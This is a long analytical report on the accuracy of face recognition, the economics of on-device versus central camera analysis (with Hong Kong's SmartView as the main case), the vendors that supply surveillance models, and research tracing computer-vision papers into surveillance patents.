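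The false alarm rate also depends on the length of the watchlist, because the system compares each passer-by with everyone on it. If q is the chance that one comparison with a stranger gives a false match, and the comparisons are independent, then for a watchlist of N faces:

f = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ N × q, when N × q is small

Ten times as many faces therefore produce about ten times as many false alarms. The National Physical Laboratory used this rule in its test of Corsight's software. It measured the error rates with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, then scaled the false alarm rates down to sizes closer to those that police use. The last three columns give the approximate number of false alerts per 100,000 unlisted passers-by:

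| Threshold | Hit rate | Watchlist of 180,000 faces | Watchlist of 18,000 | Watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1,200 | 120 | 12 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 520 | 52 | 5 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 170 | 17 | 2 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 50 | 5 | under 1 |

Suppose again that 10 listed people are in a crowd of 100,000. At a threshold of 55, precision would be 5% with the longest list, 35% with the middle one and over 80% with the shortest.

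When a watchlist gets longer, more of the people on it usually walk past the camera, so true alerts increase along with false ones. If the added people are as likely to pass as those already listed, precision hardly changes. Precision falls when an operator adds people who are unlikely to be nearby, for example by loading a national list into a system that covers one shopping street.

The formula for f also does not show which people trigger the false alerts. The test had 401 volunteers, most of whom walked past the cameras about ten times. At a threshold of 55, three of them triggered all seven false alerts. Someone who resembles a person on the list may trigger alerts repeatedly, while most people never trigger one.

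### NIST results and evidence from the street

Face recognition is very accurate on good photographs. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Vendors still compete on this NIST test, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in the latest round in August.

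In June 2026, Grother said that face search succeeds every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and of good enough quality. These conditions exclude much surveillance footage, though less each year. To demonstrate this, Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other faces and searched for it with later photographs. Current algorithms ranked it first even when the search used a picture taken from the side. They did worse on a few harder pictures, and at least one search failed to place the portrait among the top 50. The demonstration used only one man's photographs, so it does not measure overall accuracy, but broader results point the same way. ROC (2024), an American vendor, reported that in tests using police photographs, several algorithms could match a side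 view to a front view in a database of 1.6 million people about 95% of the time.

Distance causes false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that some algorithms give high scores to pairs of different people when one of the pictures is only 32 × 24 pixels. An operator can reduce this problem by ignoring very small faces, but then the system won't recognise anyone far away. Twins are a harder problem, because better cameras don't help much. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) presents NIST's separate test of face recognition in video of people who are not cooperating with the camera.

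The National Physical Laboratory's tests were closer to street conditions. Volunteers walked through real crowds on Oxford Street, at Piccadilly Circus and in Cardiff while police cameras recorded them. At a threshold of 55, the hit rate ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the day. Hit rates in practice may be lower, because all five days were sunny, the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached, and the watchlist contained good photographs taken the same day.

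Police operations have had false alarm rates far below the 0.1% in the example. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the period covered by its 2025 report and put its false alert rate at 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At that rate, scanning 100,000 people would produce 0.3 false alerts, and with the example's 9 correct alerts, precision would be 97%. South East Londoner, a local news site, found that the share of the force's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. These figures don't include a hit rate, because the police do not know how many listed people walked past without triggering an alert.

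Precision is also a poor measure of how useful a system is. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the technology with 962 arrests in a year. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that police made 173 arrests in a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, which more than 470,000 people passed. But Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on scanning over 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Both operations scanned about half a million people, so the difference probably has more to do with who was on the watchlists and where the cameras stood than with the number of faces.

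An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. In the Corsight test with 180,000 faces and a threshold of 50, the rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white people. UK police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000. With a list of 18,000 faces, the system's average rate would be 1 in 1,900, which meets this standard, but the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375, which does not. At a threshold of 55, the test produced too few false alerts to establish a difference. Grother's slides show a similar pattern for another algorithm, which wrongly matched pairs of young men from Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs from Ghana about once in 1,550.

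Eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's report involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But even if 40% of the people scanned were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 80 times. If the watchlist included many Black people, that could explain part of the imbalance, because people are more likely to be falsely matched with strangers who resemble them.

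### Why errors do not make surveillance harmless

Inaccurate systems can also be dangerous, because false matches harm people. After one false alert in London, officers held a man for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one of these cases, police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid acted on false matches when they confronted customers, banned some of them from its shops and searched an 11-year-old girl.

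Human review reduces these errors only if the reviewers are willing to overrule the software. Human review also makes an inaccurate system more useful to its operator. A detective with 50 possible matches can discard most by eye, and many of the others because the person was in another city ten minutes later. For that detective, a model that puts the right face somewhere among the 50 is nearly as good as one that always ranks it first.

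Repeated sightings also make up for a low hit rate. A system that recognises a person half the time has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of recognising them at least once at ten cameras, if its failures are independent. Real failures are not independent, since a hood can defeat all ten cameras, but most commuters show their faces and pass the same cameras every day. The small face recognisers that Setyawan and colleagues tested ranked the right person first in about half of searches with low-resolution faces. That is too unreliable to justify stopping anybody, but it may be enough to work out where someone lives and works.

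Greater accuracy would not answer the objection to monitoring everyone. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, called the scanning of over three million people alarming and noted that most of those flagged were not wanted for arrest. Its complaint would apply even if every match had been correct. A system that never makes mistakes can be more threatening than a flawed one to someone who attends a protest or visits a clinic.

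A false match can affect someone who was never near the camera. When the software mistakes a passer-by for a person on a watchlist, it adds the sighting to the watchlisted person's record. Unless someone corrects the entry, a later search will show that person on a street they did not visit.

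## What changes when the camera itself does the analysis

An operator can analyse video inside each camera, on a computer in the same building, or on central servers that receive footage from across a city. Software can recognise a face in any of these places, and servers can already do most of what automatic analysis can do. Whether small models make mass surveillance materially easier therefore depends on what an operator gains by moving the analysis off central servers.

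Hong Kong's police launched a camera programme called SmartView in April 2024. By the end of 2025, they had installed about 5,000 cameras and connected about 6,000 more belonging to other government departments and organisations. They requested HK$4.07 billion (about US$520 million) in funding to reach about 60,000 cameras in 2028 and add another 6,500 by 2031 (Hong Kong Legislative Council, *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the “SmartView” programme*, 2026).

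### Attention and network capacity

Watching 60,000 cameras around the clock would take 180,000 people in three shifts. Automatic analysis saves this labour equally whether it runs on the camera or on a server. Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung said face recognition would give the Hong Kong force "thousands of eyes", according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026).

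The savings in existing work are small. The police expect SmartView to free up staff time worth HK$19.7 million a year from 2028, which over 11 years comes to about 3% of the programme's cost. But this figure mainly covers work that officers already do, such as searching footage and managing crowds, and leaves out the watching that nobody would have paid people to do.

On-device analysis makes a much bigger difference to network capacity. Suppose a camera streams video at 4 megabits per second and sees 10,000 people a day. It could instead send one embedding per sighting, at the 8,192 bytes that NameTag uses:

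Video: 4 megabits/s ÷ 8 × 86,400 s = 43,200 megabytes a day

Embeddings: 10,000 × 8,192 bytes = 82 megabytes a day

The table extends this illustration to a network of 60,000 cameras:

| | Video | Face embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, one day | 43 gigabytes | 82 megabytes |
| 60,000 cameras, one day | 2.6 petabytes | 4.9 terabytes |
| Average traffic from 60,000 cameras | 240 gigabits/s | 0.46 gigabits/s |
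| Storage for 60,000 cameras | 78 petabytes for 30 days | 0.88 petabytes for 180 days |

The embeddings take up about 530 times less space than the video. A one-gigabit office connection could carry the whole city's embeddings at the average data rate, although the rate would be higher at rush hour. Adding a 20-kilobyte picture of each face would raise the daily total to about 280 megabytes per camera, still 150 times less than the video.

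Network capacity is expensive. The Hong Kong police budgeted HK$1.31 billion for optical fibre, almost a third of their request. RTHK's *Govt seeks funding to expand CCTV system* (2026) reports that Security Secretary Chris Tang told legislators the cameras account for only about 1% of the cost. The police plan to add or connect roughly 55,500 cameras, so the fibre costs about US$3,000 per camera, ten times the price of a Jetson board that can detect people at full video speed. A city that wanted only records of faces could put such a board beside each camera and send the embeddings over the mobile network.

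Police usually want the footage too, as evidence and to watch incidents as they happen. A camera could keep a month of video on a 1.3-terabyte drive and send only the clips that investigators request, but the evidence could be lost if someone stole or smashed the camera. An operator who requires live video from every camera has to pay for the network anyway, so on-device analysis saves little of that cost.

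A central server can save the same storage by computing the embeddings and then deleting the video, so the saving does not require on-device analysis. Hong Kong's police delete footage after about 30 days but keep data from face recognition for up to 180 days, according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), which compiles local press reports. The police reportedly justified the longer period partly by saying that the data take up very little space. The reports differ on whether the stored data include pictures of faces or only records such as times and places. In the illustration above, six months of embeddings take up about 1% as much space as one month of video.

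### Computing, electricity and visibility

Limited server computing constrains even a well-funded police force. A Hong Kong superintendent quoted in the same compilation of press reports said that face recognition will not run on every camera because computing resources are limited, though the force can direct them to particular cameras for round-the-clock analysis. This is good evidence that small models could make a difference, because if every camera had its own processor, each new camera would add the computing power it needed, and the police would no longer have to choose where to run face recognition.

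But the police could also ease this constraint by running lighter models on their servers. A model that needs half as much arithmetic per frame lets the same server handle up to twice as many cameras. Efficient models can therefore extend surveillance even if none run inside a camera.

Electricity use matters little where cameras have mains power. An extra 12 watts for each of 60,000 cameras would total 720 kilowatts, and central servers would also use electricity to do the same work. On a battery-powered camera, on-device analysis saves the energy needed to transmit video but uses energy for processing, so whether it saves energy overall depends on how often the camera has something to analyse.

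A large wired network is hard for outsiders to miss. Hong Kong's police had to ask legislators for money, explain the plan and arrange for thousands of fibre connections. A small system that analyses video locally may not need a public budget or a cloud account. It sends no constant stream of video that a network administrator might notice, and no cloud provider can cut the operator off. A camera that recognises faces can also look the same from the street as one that only records.

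Operators of central systems can be secretive too. Police Commissioner Chow Yat-ming said the force would not disclose SmartView's technical details, according to 星島日報's *警務處處長周一鳴：銳眼計劃下周一啟動人面識別功能* (2026). Software on a consumer's device can be easier to investigate than software on a server. Outside analysts could examine NameTag because Meta had put it in an app that anyone could download.

### The falling cost of following people

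Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, argue that the high cost of surveillance once worked as an unwritten right to privacy. They start from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the case that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because following someone for weeks took so many people that police rarely did it.

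Bankston and Soltani estimated that following a car covertly for 28 days with five agents in five cars would cost $184,800. Attaching a radio beeper to the suspect's car would reduce this to $70,760, because two agents in one car could follow the signal. A GPS tracker would cost $240, because agents would only need to install and remove it.

They propose a rule of thumb for US courts. If a new technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and constitutional protections should apply. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The savings from using a beeper fall well short of that factor, while the savings from GPS far exceed it. They add that the cost of tracking each person approaches zero when a system tracks many people at once.

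Bankston and Soltani's estimates leave out equipment and the time needed to review the results, which are major costs for a camera network. The Hong Kong budget includes equipment, maintenance and staff, and comes to HK$5.69 billion over 11 years. With about 7.5 million residents, that is roughly 2.4 US cents per person per day. By Bankston and Soltani's figures, a team of five agents following one person on foot costs $6,000 a day, about 250,000 times as much.

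The two methods are not equivalent, because a team can follow its target almost anywhere, while cameras cover only certain places and only some run face recognition. Even so, the cost gap is so wide that citywide surveillance easily passes the tenfold test. Hong Kong reached this price with a wired network, so most of the fall in cost did not depend on cameras that analyse their own footage.

On-device analysis would reduce the cost further, but by much less than a factor of ten. Removing the fibre would cut the police's HK$4.07 billion request by about a third. Even if all the fibre, hardware and software were free, 37% of the request would remain, mostly for installation, support and contract staff. Analysis in the camera is a useful saving for a city that already has money and cables, but it could make surveillance feasible for an operator who would otherwise have to run a cable to a remote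 site or rent servers.

### Cameras without a cable or a data centre

A battery-powered camera can save energy by sleeping until a motion sensor or microcontroller wakes it. If 100 people pass each day and a 12-watt computer runs for 10 seconds each time, the computer uses 3.3 watt-hours a day. A laptop battery that could run it continuously for four hours would then last about two weeks, or somewhat less because some parts stay awake.

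Such a camera needs no network connection. A hundred embeddings a day take up about 820 kilobytes, so a 32-gigabyte memory card could hold a century of them. Someone could collect the card by hand, or the camera could send each day's records in a few seconds at night.

This would not work on a busy shopping street. With 10,000 sightings a day at 10 seconds each, the computer would never sleep and would still fall behind. A hidden battery camera is better suited to a footpath, a back door or the entrance to a meeting hall. Many of them could amount to mass surveillance of a town, but somebody would have to place every camera and keep replacing the batteries. For now, these devices more obviously help someone who wants to watch a particular group.

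Vehicles have plenty of power but no fibre connection. The Hong Kong Police Force already mounts SmartView cameras on some of its vehicles. A car that did its own face recognition or number-plate reading would need to send only the results, and could keep working where reception is poor.

The same advantage applies to drones. Crow's Nest's daily news digest *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) lists three US police forces, in St. Louis, Howard County and Oakland, that had launched or proposed drones to stream live video of emergencies. These programmes send the video elsewhere, so they do not depend on an onboard model. With one, a drone could keep following a person after losing its connection, and the extra 12 watts would be small compared with the power it needs to fly.

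Wearable cameras can get better views than cameras on poles because smart glasses often capture faces up close and from the front, which reduces recognition errors caused by distance and angle. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) warns of a more gradual danger from cameras and biometric sensors on glasses, watches and doorbells. It argues that privacy law relies on social norms to decide what counts as a violation, but people get used to being watched. If the law ignores each small intrusion, it helps make the next one seem normal. On-device models could have this effect even if no single camera changed much.

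Householders and shops can also build surveillance networks that the police later use. *Surveillance deputies* (2023) observes that civilians buy and install devices such as Ring doorbells, and that the state regularly seeks access to the data. If the recordings are on a company's servers, investigators may be able to get footage of many homes from that company. Keeping the recordings on each doorbell makes this kind of surveillance harder, because investigators then have to approach the householders or find another way into every device.

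### When local processing protects privacy

A camera that analyses images itself can delete them immediately. If it counts the people on a station platform, for example, it can send only the total, so someone who broke into the station's database would have no faces to search. A central server could do the same counting, but the camera would first have to send it the pictures, which gives attackers and curious employees more chances to copy them.

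Privacy depends mainly on what the camera stores and what it sends on. The sizes below are for the camera in the earlier illustration:

| What the camera sends | Size per day | What a recipient could do later |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | 43 gigabytes | Run any analysis, including ones nobody had planned |
| Video with blurred faces | About the same | See what happened, and perhaps recognise people by their clothes or walk |
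| A face embedding for each sighting | 82 megabytes | Search for anyone whose photograph they have |
| Alerts about people on a watchlist | Usually a few kilobytes | See where those people went |
| A count of people for each minute | About 6 kilobytes | See how busy the place was |

A manufacturer could truthfully promise that "images never leave the camera" for any of the last three designs. But an operator could use the embeddings to reconstruct the movements of someone who was not under suspicion at the time, given a photograph of that person and the model that produced the embeddings. The minute-by-minute counts would not allow this. Deleting video is therefore a weak safeguard if the camera has already extracted the information needed to recognise people.

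Watchlist alerts fall between these two. A camera can immediately delete the embeddings that do not match, but it has to store the list. A list of 18,000 faces takes up about 147 megabytes. That fits easily on a small computer, but a thief who stole one camera might be able to extract the whole list. Keeping the list on a central server avoids this risk but requires sending everyone's embeddings there.

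Once images leave the camera, its manufacturer may lose control over how people analyse them. Flock, an American company that sells number-plate cameras, says it will not add face recognition to its devices. Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026), which summarises a 404 Media investigation, describes another company's offer to get around this limit. VIDIZMO told a police official in Tennessee that its platform could combine Flock data with other evidence and search it "by face, vehicle, or object".

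VIDIZMO's chief executive told 404 Media that the company had not yet run face recognition on Flock footage or built the necessary export tool, so this was only a sales pitch. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) presents it as an example of how someone could add identification downstream of the camera. Flock's policy would be much harder to circumvent if the cameras sent only the characters on each plate, because there would be no images of faces to analyze. But police would then lose the pictures they use to check whether the camera read the plate correctly.

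Software updates can also undo a privacy promise. An operator might install cameras to count people and later load a face recogniser onto the same processor, and passers-by would not be able to tell. A sensor that captures each person as only a dozen pixels offers stronger protection, because no update can recover details it never recorded. The cheapest hardware is sometimes the safest for this reason, although buyers who want flexibility will usually choose something more capable.

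### Where existing systems run their models

Hong Kong switched on face recognition in its CCTV network on 16 November 2026. The network also monitors crowds and reads number plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). Investigators can search stored footage for a suspect or ask for an alert when a missing person appears. In an October trial, the system found a missing person in their eighties within an hour and a half of the person being reported missing.

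The analysis almost certainly runs mainly on central servers. The police asked for fibre to carry the footage, more powerful processors for the system that manages it, and an "AI-powered video analytics toolbox". They can also move limited computing resources from one camera to another, which implies that the cameras share a pool of processors. The police have not publicly confirmed where the analysis runs, and some cameras might do part of it themselves, such as reading number plates.

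The police credit the network with helping to detect 2,192 criminal cases and arrest 2,831 people by the end of October, before face recognition arrived, although the figures do not show how many of these cases they would have solved anyway. Central analysis also lets the police enforce their own rules in one place. An officer ranked inspector or above reportedly has to approve each use of face recognition, and *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) relays a police statement that officers will review every result before acting. A central system can block unapproved searches and log the rest. The same rules would be harder to enforce across thousands of independent cameras.

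Project NOLA, a private nonprofit in New Orleans, built a large camera network without running it through the city government. *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (2026), a critical article in the magazine Current Affairs, puts the network at around 1,500 cameras in 2015 and cites the broadcaster NPR's estimate of more than 5,000 by 2025. Homes and businesses have cameras installed and pay a monthly "cloud fee" starting at $20. The group added face recognition in 2022.

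The cloud fee suggests that the cameras send footage to remote servers, but either the servers or the cameras could be matching the faces. Either way, the network shows that a private operator does not need to own a data centre. Project NOLA spread the cost among property owners, who each paid for a camera and got access to its footage. A small model might have reduced the fee, but the group added face recognition four years before Setyawan and colleagues published their fast recognisers for phones.

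A product from the American company Vsblty is closer to what worries people who publish small models. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Vsblty brings facial recognition to four-camera edge AI platform* that it handles up to four cameras and offers face recognition, number-plate detection and other security analysis without cloud processing. Because it serves several cameras, it is probably a box on the premises that receives their video, though the analysis could also run in the cameras.

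A local box has most of the advantages of on-device analysis. Four streams at 4 megabits per second each total 16 megabits per second, which an ordinary office network can carry, and nothing has to go over the internet. The box can be larger, better cooled and more powerful than a computer inside a camera, so its models do not have to be especially small. The owner does not always need new cameras, either. In August 2026, the security company 3xLOGIC released software that adds face recognition to existing network cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *3xLOGIC Launches VIGIL 13.5 with AI Bridge and Face Recognition* (2026).

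Efficient models probably matter most to buyers of products like these. A shop or landlord can start recognising visitors without laying fibre, renting servers or seeking public funding. One such system covers only a few doors, but a chain that installed it in every branch and shared the embeddings could follow customers across a country. At 82 megabytes per camera per day, 1,000 branches with four cameras each would send about 330 gigabytes a day, roughly as much as eight cameras streaming video.

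## Where surveillance operators get their vision models

An operator can develop its own vision model, license one from a company, download a free one or build one from a published paper. A research group that withholds its code and weights stops people from downloading that one model and makes its paper harder to use, but does not affect what companies sell. The effect of withholding therefore depends on who the operator is.

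### National agencies

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone's face and get back possible names and dates of birth. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, confirmed in its 2025 inventory of AI systems that NEC supplies the face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. NEC is the Japanese company whose algorithm did so well in NIST's tests.

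According to DHS, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses NEC as its vendor and owns and operates the models. The app shows ICE agents the results, but ICE does not deal with NEC directly. DHS says both contractors and in-house staff developed the app, so even a wealthy agency may combine several sources.

The DHS face-scanning app sends pictures to CBP's systems for matching, so it doesn't need a small model. Matching requires photographs to compare them with, and Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) describes government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. Someone with an equally good recogniser but no such database could not identify most of the people ICE stops.

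Agencies can also pay for technology that is not yet on the market. US Special Operations Command funded long-range face recognition at Rank One Computing, a Denver company that said its software could identify a face from up to a kilometre away. Outsiders see only part of this work, because published papers leave out classified research and unpublished work in industry (*Surveillance in the CV Literature*, CSET, Georgetown University). If a university group withheld a model that an agency wanted, the agency could pay engineers to rebuild it.

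### Police forces

Police forces mostly buy finished products. Departments across the United States use other vendors' tools that contain Rank One's algorithms, according to WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*. The US Marshals Service bought Rank One's face recognition to confirm prisoners' identities during transport, and the Navy's police bought its video tool, ROC Watch.

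Some police forces get their tools from other government agencies. In November 2025, CBP provided a face recognition app to state and local police, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. It also lists a contract between ICE and Clearview AI, which collects photographs from the web and sells searches of them.

A police force that buys a complete tool does not need to install weights from a university's website, and its officers may not know whose model the tool contains. A researcher's refusal to release code and weights would affect the force mainly by delaying its vendor's product or making it worse or more expensive.

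### Camera makers and software vendors

Vendors stand to gain the most from a public release because they employ engineers who can read a paper, test the code and build the method into a product. They also have alternatives to any one release. Meta wrote the NameTag software itself, but the software's face recogniser derives from SFace, a published design. In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had also licensed Rank One's face recognition for a test version of the same app.

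The licence covers face recognition and liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera, not a photograph or mask. It allows up to 10 million face templates, the industry's name for stored embeddings. Ten million embeddings of the size NameTag uses would take up about 82 gigabytes. The limit does not show that Meta stored any faces, and WIRED found no sign that the software was ever active for users. Meta would not explain why it bought the licence, and Rank One declined to comment.

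The licence was still active when WIRED published its story, although Meta had already removed the face recognition from the app. Rank One, which now calls itself ROC, gets about 80% of its revenue from governments. Biometric Update's *Meta licensed ROC facial recognition, liveness for smart glasses project* reports that the company has contracts with the US Army and Navy departments. The same supplier can therefore serve the military, police and a company making consumer devices.

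Meta develops some of the best-known general image models, so it had the expertise. It may have wanted a tested product to compare with its own, or a quicker way to build a prototype. If a research group had refused to share its weights with Meta, the company would still have had its own software and Rank One's.

Smaller vendors also have plenty of choice. By February 2023, NIST had evaluated more than 300 face search algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. New companies keep entering, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports first entries from Iris ID and the Vietnamese company FPT Telecom in NIST's test of whether two photographs show the same person.

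Most of these algorithms are secret. Developers, mostly commercial suppliers, submit them to NIST as compiled "black-box" files, so NIST cannot describe how they work (NIST, 2020). The companies withhold their code to protect their business, but they sell the use of it to police and border agencies. Withholding code keeps a model out of surveillance only if its owner also refuses to sell it for that purpose.

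Some vendors do much of their own research. *Imagining machine vision* describes a promotional video in which the Chinese company CloudWalk lists face recognition, crowd counting and re-identification among its research areas. Advertising is weak evidence of what a company developed itself, but CloudWalk also came first in several categories of the 2023 NIST test.

### Shops and employers

Shops can subscribe to a service that includes the model. Facewatch, a British company, runs face recognition for retailers and warns staff when someone on its watchlist walks in. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company will soon alert the police too, about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters. Civil liberties groups called this a "dangerous escalation". A shop could use a free model instead, but it would lose the shared watchlist and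 the link to the police.

Employers buy in much the same way. In February 2024, the UK's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres. Serco had bought the system from the software supplier ShopWorks. Clocking in is an easy task for a face recogniser because employees stand still in front of the camera and the watchlist is short, so an older or weaker model would be good enough.

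### Private individuals

Private individuals are less likely to get a contract with a face recognition company, but they can use public websites. In October 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a system that identified strangers through Meta's smart glasses. The glasses streamed video to Instagram, and a computer picked out the faces and submitted them to PimEyes, a public search engine for faces. A language model extracted names from the web pages that PimEyes found, and other websites supplied home addresses.

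The students wanted to warn people and did not publish their code. However, the services they had combined remained open to anyone, so withholding the code meant only that a copycat would have to do some programming.

A stalker may only want to know when one particular woman passes a window. This requires a watchlist of one face, made from a few photographs that the stalker may already have. A free detector and recogniser running on a cheap computer would be enough, and no vendor would have a chance to refuse the sale. There is little public evidence of stalkers doing this, and many have easier methods, such as hiding a tracking tag in a bag. Still, individuals depend more on free models than the other operators do, because they have the least money and expertise.

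### From research papers to surveillance patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of how vision research reaches surveillance products. It links more than 19,000 papers published from 1990 to 2020 at CVPR, the field's leading conference, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*.

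The group defined surveillance very broadly, as gathering, extracting or attending to data that someone can connect to other people, whether individuals or groups. This covers police face searches, but also systems that count shoppers or recommend clothes based on what a customer has looked at. The monitoring doesn't have to be secret, harmful or aimed at a whole population.

Six researchers read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents line by line. The sample contained ten pairs a year, each consisting of a paper and a patent that cites it. They gave every document one label, for the most specific kind of human data it targeted. More than one person labelled half of the documents, and the readers settled disagreements by discussion. These are the results:

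| Most specific kind of data | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "objects" or "images" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extract data about humans. These totals cover more than surveillance in the ordinary sense, since a method for mapping the furniture in an office would count under "human spaces". The figures for bodies and body parts, 71% of papers and 65% of patents, are closer to what most people mean by surveillance, but they also include hand tracking for games and pedestrian detection for cars.

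The researchers also looked for inventions that keep all data under the control of the person they describe, such as a health monitor that nobody else can read, but found none among the 200 documents. This suggests that few inventors present local processing as a way to give people control of their own data. It does not show that every system sends data elsewhere, because the papers rarely specified where the data would go.

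For the full collection, software classified a patent as surveillance if it contained at least one word from a list. The list includes "surveillance", "license plate" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "office", "street", "man" and "ad". The group tested each word by reading ten random patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory.

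Ten patents are too few to measure a word's error rate well. If 26% of the patents containing a word had nothing to do with surveillance, ten chosen at random would all be relevant about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Other errors make the count too low. The citation database was over 99% accurate but found only 78% of the real links, and for some patents the software could search only the abstract. Kalluri and colleagues therefore call their keyword counts lower bounds, which accounts for the missing text but not for false matches.

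By this method, vision papers contributed to more than 11,000 surveillance patents. The number of papers that such patents cite rose more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The preprint's figures show where the increase came from:

| | 1990s | 2010s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers cited in any patent | 664 | 2,327 | 3.5 times |
| Share cited in surveillance patents | 50% | 79% | 1.6 times |
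| Papers cited in surveillance patents | about 330 | about 1,840 | 5.5 times |

Each column covers eight years, because the conference did not take place in two years of the 1990s and the group left out 2018 and 2019, whose papers had not had enough time to be cited in patents. Most of the rise came from growth in the total number of papers that patents cite. The rising share is better evidence that the field's applications shifted towards people, though a longer patent is also more likely to contain a word from the list.

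The pattern is widespread. Among institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries and 69% of subfields. The United States and China produced by far the most papers cited in surveillance patents. The percentages leave out papers that no patent cites, so they don't show that most vision research is cited in surveillance patents.

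The study also found that authors often described people as "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but its first figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the categories in tiny lettering. Someone who decides which models to withhold by searching for words such as "surveillance" or "face" would miss papers like this one.

A patent citation shows that an inventor, lawyer or patent examiner considered a paper relevant. The invention may build on the paper, or the patent may mention it only to explain how the invention differs. A citation does not show that anyone used the paper's code or weights, that a company built the invention or that an operator installed it. Many patents never lead to a product, and some surveillance systems use research that no patent cites.

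The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies, which is more cautious than the title in *Nature* and fits the evidence better. The study is strong evidence that published ideas reach people who want to build such systems. But it cannot show whether withholding weights would have stopped them, because it tracks papers and did not compare those released with code or weights to those released without them.

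### Conference sponsors

Companies with an interest in surveillance also help pay for the conferences where researchers present this work. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. It found that 44% had documented military or surveillance ties. About 30% of those sponsors did not advertise their ties.

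They searched each sponsor's website, then news reports and other public sources, then checked the names against six databases of military and surveillance companies. They labelled 136 sponsors as military and 70 as surveillance. A company involved in both counted only as military, so the number with surveillance ties is probably higher than 70. One researcher did most of the labelling, and the other reviewed the surveillance cases.

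Of the sponsors that the business database Crunchbase lists under face recognition, 83% had surveillance ties. The overall figure of 44% is harder to interpret because it counts a large company with one defence contract the same as an arms manufacturer. Garcia and Katirai did record whether such work was a company's main business, and for most sponsors with ties it was not.

A 2020 competition to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour attracted 151 participants and more than 1,800 entries. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company that later became Oosto, labelled the images and paid the €2,000 in prizes. Its main clients include Israeli authorities, and its systems operate across the Occupied Palestinian Territory.

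Garcia and Katirai argue that a company in this position has a commercial reason to want "fair" face recognition, since many systems are less accurate for people who are not white. They do not show that AnyVision used any of the winning methods, and they acknowledge that one cannot tell from sponsorship data how particular research reached a weapon or surveillance system. Still, the case makes it harder to decide what to withhold, because work that reduces wrongful stops can also make surveillance of a minority more effective.

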